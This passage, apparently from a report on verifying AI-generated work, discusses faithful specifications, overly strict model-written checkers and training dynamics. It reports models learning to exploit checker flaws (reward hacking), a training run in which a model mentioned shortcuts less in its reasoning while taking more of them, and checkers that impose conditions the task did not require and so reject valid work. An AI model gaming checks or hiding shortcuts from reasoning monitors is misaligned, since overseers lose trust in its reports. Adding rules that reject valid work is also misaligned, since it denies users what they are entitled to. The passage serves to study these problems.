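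Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition that uses the specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some failures may have come from translating the programs into Rust or from faulty tests. Others probably came from specifications that referred to the right definitions but defined them too loosely.

### Specifications that follow the program

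A model that writes a specification while looking at the program may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), using 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models the original requirement and the program without telling them that the program was wrong. Verifying the program against a faithful specification should fail.

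Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was classed as faithful. In many other cases, verification failed for an unrelated reason, such as invalid syntax or a mistake in the specification. The table shows the cases where the specification had valid syntax and the wrong program passed:

| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Wrong programs that passed | Specification copied the wrong behaviour | Specification was too weak |
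|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

In all three models, specifications that let a wrong program through had more often reproduced the program's error than simply been too weak. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the exact split is uncertain. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the models might have done better with it.

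For correct programs, verification succeeded for 18.5% of specifications when the models saw both the requirement and the program, and for 22.7% when they saw only the program. Omitting the requirement made proofs easier because a specification that mirrors the code is often easy to prove, so a high pass rate can mislead. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how plausible a program looks, but that doesn't protect the system if the model writing the specification relies on the program to decide what is correct.

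### Checking programs that refuse valid work

The model-written checkers in *VerifierBench* tended to be too strict rather than too trusting. All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 95% of invalid work but accepted only 67% of valid work.

In detailed records for nine models, programs that rejected everything produced 88–96% of each model's false rejections. Such a program never accepts bad work, so a developer who tested it only on bad work would think it was perfect.

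The researchers examined 16 faulty checkers in detail to see why this happens. Each imposed a condition that the task didn't require. In one banking task, an agent had to process a credit card application and could look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that omitted this lookup from its list of permitted tools, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

The models had tested their checkers, but the tests didn't reveal the problem. For eight of the 16 checkers, every test solution already met the unnecessary condition. For the other eight, the model submitted the checker without ever getting a correct solution to pass. The 16 cases were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is.

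These failures are the opposite of those caused by belief bias, which leads people to accept too much. They do fit a shared blind spot, because the same mistaken assumption shaped both the checker and its tests. Running each checker on one solution known to be correct would reveal any that reject everything. Finding narrower mistakes requires several valid solutions that differ in ways the task allows.

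### Training against the checker

Training can in effect reward an AI generator for getting wrong answers past a checker, whereas nothing rewards a person's intuition for getting past their own reflection. Developers often have a model produce many answers, score them with a checker, and adjust the model so that answers like the accepted ones become more likely. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, training makes those more likely too. A closer human comparison is a student who learns over many exams what a particular examiner overlooks, but that involves two people rather than one person reasoning alone.

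A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that 90% of a generator's errors pass the checker 10% of the time, and the other 10% pass it 50% of the time. After each round of training, the mix of errors matches the mix that the checker accepted in the round before:

| Rounds of training | Share of errors that are hard to catch | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
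| 2 | 74% | 39% |
| 3 | 93% | 47% |

The checker hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has more than tripled. Training also rewards right answers, so the total number of errors may fall. The example shows only how the remaining errors change.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a checker errs at random, right answers can still earn more reward than wrong ones on average. The difference is:

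*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

*J* is the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In theory, a generator learns more slowly as *J* falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0 and gets worse below it. One study reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the verdicts were right. But Llama 3.1 8B got much worse when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't explain.

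A checker's errors are more dangerous when the generator can learn to trigger them. In one controlled experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. A model trained with it answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. Training can make a rare flaw common, so a low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee safety. But the model has to produce the flaw often enough to benefit from it. In another study, weak software tests inflated the training score without lowering accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model never learned to exploit them.

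This evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. In the meantime, a developer can follow Gupta and Joshi's advice to measure both error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. A check that plays no part in training is also useful, because training can't directly reward the generator for passing it.

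### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful to a checker. Developers often read that reasoning for signs that the model is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Google examined an existing training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning, which put direct pressure on what the model wrote.

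Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the written reasoning would then fall from about 89 to 80, and the number omitted would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would see slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

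In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Even so, it adds another cause of missed errors. The checker relies on evidence that has become less honest, which has little to do with the checker's own reasoning.

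### What holds for any checker

Some predictions hold for any checker, whether a person, a model or a program, because they follow from probability. One is that as a generator makes fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's rejections will be mistaken, if the checker's own error rates stay the same. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. On average, it will reject 9.5 wrong answers and 49.5 right ones, so about 84% of its rejections will be mistaken.

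The two error rates also determine how much a verifier's approval raises the odds that an answer is right, as in *Odds Law*. In Vempaty and colleagues' HumanEval experiment, the verifier's logic was sound, but it accepted at least 96% of the programs that failed the extended tests. Even if it also accepted every program that passed them, its approval raised the odds that a program was right by only about 4%.

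Selection also works the same way for every checker. As in Han's theory of repeated checks, errors that pass one check are harder to catch on average than the original errors, unless all errors are equally hard to catch. In the training example, this effect raises the false acceptance rate from 14% to 24% after one round.

In the extreme case, the monitor is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input, so running it again catches nothing new. If a proof checker accepts a wrong program because the specification is faulty, it will accept that program every time it runs. Catching the error takes a different check, such as tests written from the original requirement or a person who compares the specification with what the user asked for.
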